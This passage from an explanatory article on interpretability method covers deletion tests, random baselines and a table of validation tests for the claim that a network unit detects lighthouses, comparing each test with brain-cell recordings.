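If deleting the matched units had done as much damage, the claim that the network uses this unit in particular would have failed. If deleting the unit had done no damage, the researcher would have had to check for backup units before dropping the claim. Tests of learned features need a random comparison at this step too. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether editing features could change specific facts in a language model's answers. Partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

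The tests support the claim that the lighthouse unit responds to about 80% of photographed lighthouses and 0.5% of other photographs, and that the network relies on it to recognise lighthouses. Most of the other photographs it responds to show other towers. The rates depend on the threshold and the collection of photographs, so the researcher should report these with the rates.

### The tests and what each excludes

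| Test | Artifact it excludes | Possible on a brain cell? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | A high score from choosing and scoring a unit on the same data | Yes, in a second session with the same cell | Both sets may share the same flaw |
| Shuffled labels | A link that the search would find by chance | Yes, by redrawing the order of the whole session | A tower unit would also pass |
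| Correction for the number of units | A lucky winner among thousands | Yes | Needs an honest count of everything tried, and can miss weak units |
| Realistic mix | High precision that comes from a test set full of the concept | Barely, since 100 silent responses rule out only rates above about 3% | Rare concepts need very large samples |
| Near misses | A label that is too broad or slightly wrong | Yes, with a few chosen pictures | Covers only the near misses someone thought of |
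| New forms | A response to one style or medium | Yes, with drawings and with written or spoken names | A response to a name may depend on its spelling or sound |
| Full range of activation | A label that fits only the strongest responses | Partly, for the few pictures shown | Takes a lot of labelling, and can miss rare examples at weak levels |
| Second dataset | A pattern peculiar to one collection | Partly, while the electrode still picks up the same cell | Both collections may lack the same things |
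| Untrained networks | Selectivity that random wiring produces | No | The result depends on which parts are random |
| Random directions | A concept that is as easy to find in any mixture of units | Yes, if researchers record many cells together | A better direction than the unit may still exist |
| Deletion against matched units | A response that the system does not use, or damage that any similar unit would cause | Not for one chosen cell in a patient | Other units can hide the effect |
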